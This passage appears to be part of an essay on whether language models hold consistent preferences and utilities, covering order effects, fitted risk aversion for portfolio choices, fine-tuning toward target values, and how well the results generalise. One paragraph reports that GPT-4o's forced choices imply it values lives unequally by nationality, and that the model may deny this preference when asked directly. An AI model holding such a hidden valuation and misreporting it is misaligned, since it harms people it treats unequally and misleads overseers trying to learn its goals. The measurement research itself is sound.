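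Inconsistent answers are easier to excuse when the questions differ more. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to 23 general questions with their choices in particular cases. On average, the probability of following a given principle changed by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 reversed completely on one question about risk.

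Whether these shifts are inconsistent depends on which features of a case should matter. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one case a car must hit either five pedestrians or one other person, and in another it must hit either five or two. Someone could accept the first sacrifice and refuse the second without contradiction, because the second kills one more person. Another general question was whether people put looks before money when choosing partners, and the model then had to choose a partner as "Peter" or as "Kate". A belief about what most people do does not restrict what Peter does. But if a model agrees that models should avoid gender stereotypes and then assigns "he" to an engineer and "she" to a nurse, it is hard to find a feature of the case that justifies the choice.

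Researchers also disagree about which answer reveals the preference. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from many forced choices that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that the model may deny any such preference if asked directly, and they trust the calculation over the denial. They may be right, but the mismatch alone does not show whether the calculated preference or the denial would govern the model's behavior.

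### Error or preference?

When a language model's choice changes with the order or labels of the options, or with the wording of the prompt, we can call the model inconsistent or say that these details are part of what it responds to. The second interpretation always fits if we treat every prompt as a separate set of options, just as any sequence of actions is best under some reward defined on whole histories, so we need evidence to choose between the two.

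The regularity of the effect can be tested by estimating it on some portfolios and using the estimate to predict choices among others. If a 2-point bonus for coming first predicts those choices, the model responds to position. This does not show that the model values position, because errors can also be regular, as when a bathroom scale always reads a kilogram too high.

Order and wording can also carry information, as frog's legs did for the diner. A model trained on human writing might treat the first option as the one the questioner favours. An experimenter could state in the prompt that a program has shuffled the options. If the order then stops affecting the choice, the model was inferring something from it.

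To test whether a model values position itself, an experimenter could let it choose whether its preferred portfolio comes first, or see whether it accepts a lower return to have it there. This test would separate Maurice from someone with a mere excuse. Buchanan and Foster point out that when the portfolios are identical, the investor ends up with the same holdings whichever label the model picks, so the outcomes don't differ in any way that a preference about position could concern.

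Extra reasoning gives weaker evidence. It made the GPT-5.4 models more consistent, which suggests that many of their reversals were slips. But by Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, behaviour alone cannot show whether the quick answer or the answer after reasoning expresses the goal, and which is the mistake.

Looking inside the model might help more. Mazeika and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict an outcome's utility from the network's internal activity, and for larger models it predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did. A stronger test would be to train the classifier on one wording and apply it to others. If it predicted the same utilities while the model's answers differed, that would suggest the model represents one value and the wording distorts the answer at a later stage.

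When choices change with labels or order, error seems a much better explanation, because it is hard to think of a reason to care whether a portfolio is called "A". Changes in wording are harder to interpret, because two sentences that the experimenter regards as equivalent may suggest different facts, which would make different choices reasonable.

### Beyond the questions in the test

If a model passes, some utility function fits its answers to the questions it was asked. Ford and colleagues say that passing their test would establish nothing about new items or prompts. The problem is worse in a narrow domain, because more goals lead to the same answers to every question in it.

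Buchanan and Foster's portfolios illustrate this. They fitted each model with the formula

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ the standard deviation and β the aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Take a portfolio with a return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 9% and 30%. The formula favours the riskier one if β is below 4/856, or about 0.0047, so Qwen should take it and Ministral should not. This is a real prediction about portfolios that the models might never have met.

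But a model could fit the formula because it avoids risk generally, because it has absorbed the conventions of financial textbooks, or because it imitates a cautious adviser whenever a prompt mentions portfolios. Asking it to choose between two medical treatments, or to gamble with a user's files, would distinguish these explanations. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that the preferences they measure may not describe behaviour outside portfolio choices, and that people's attitudes to risk also differ between domains.

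They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, towards two target values of β, one close to zero and the other 0.0045. The model's choices matched the targets closely, so developers can instil a consistent attitude to portfolio risk. To claim that they had instilled an attitude to risk in general, they would have to test the model on choices that look nothing like the training questions.

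Mazeika and colleagues also tested their fitted utilities outside their own format, with open questions such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. That is good evidence that the utilities describe more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". But up to 40% of the answers did not have the highest utility, even though the model had only to name a painting. An agent that can spend money or run programs faces choices that nobody has listed as options, and its developers would have to observe those choices to learn whether the same utilities fit them.
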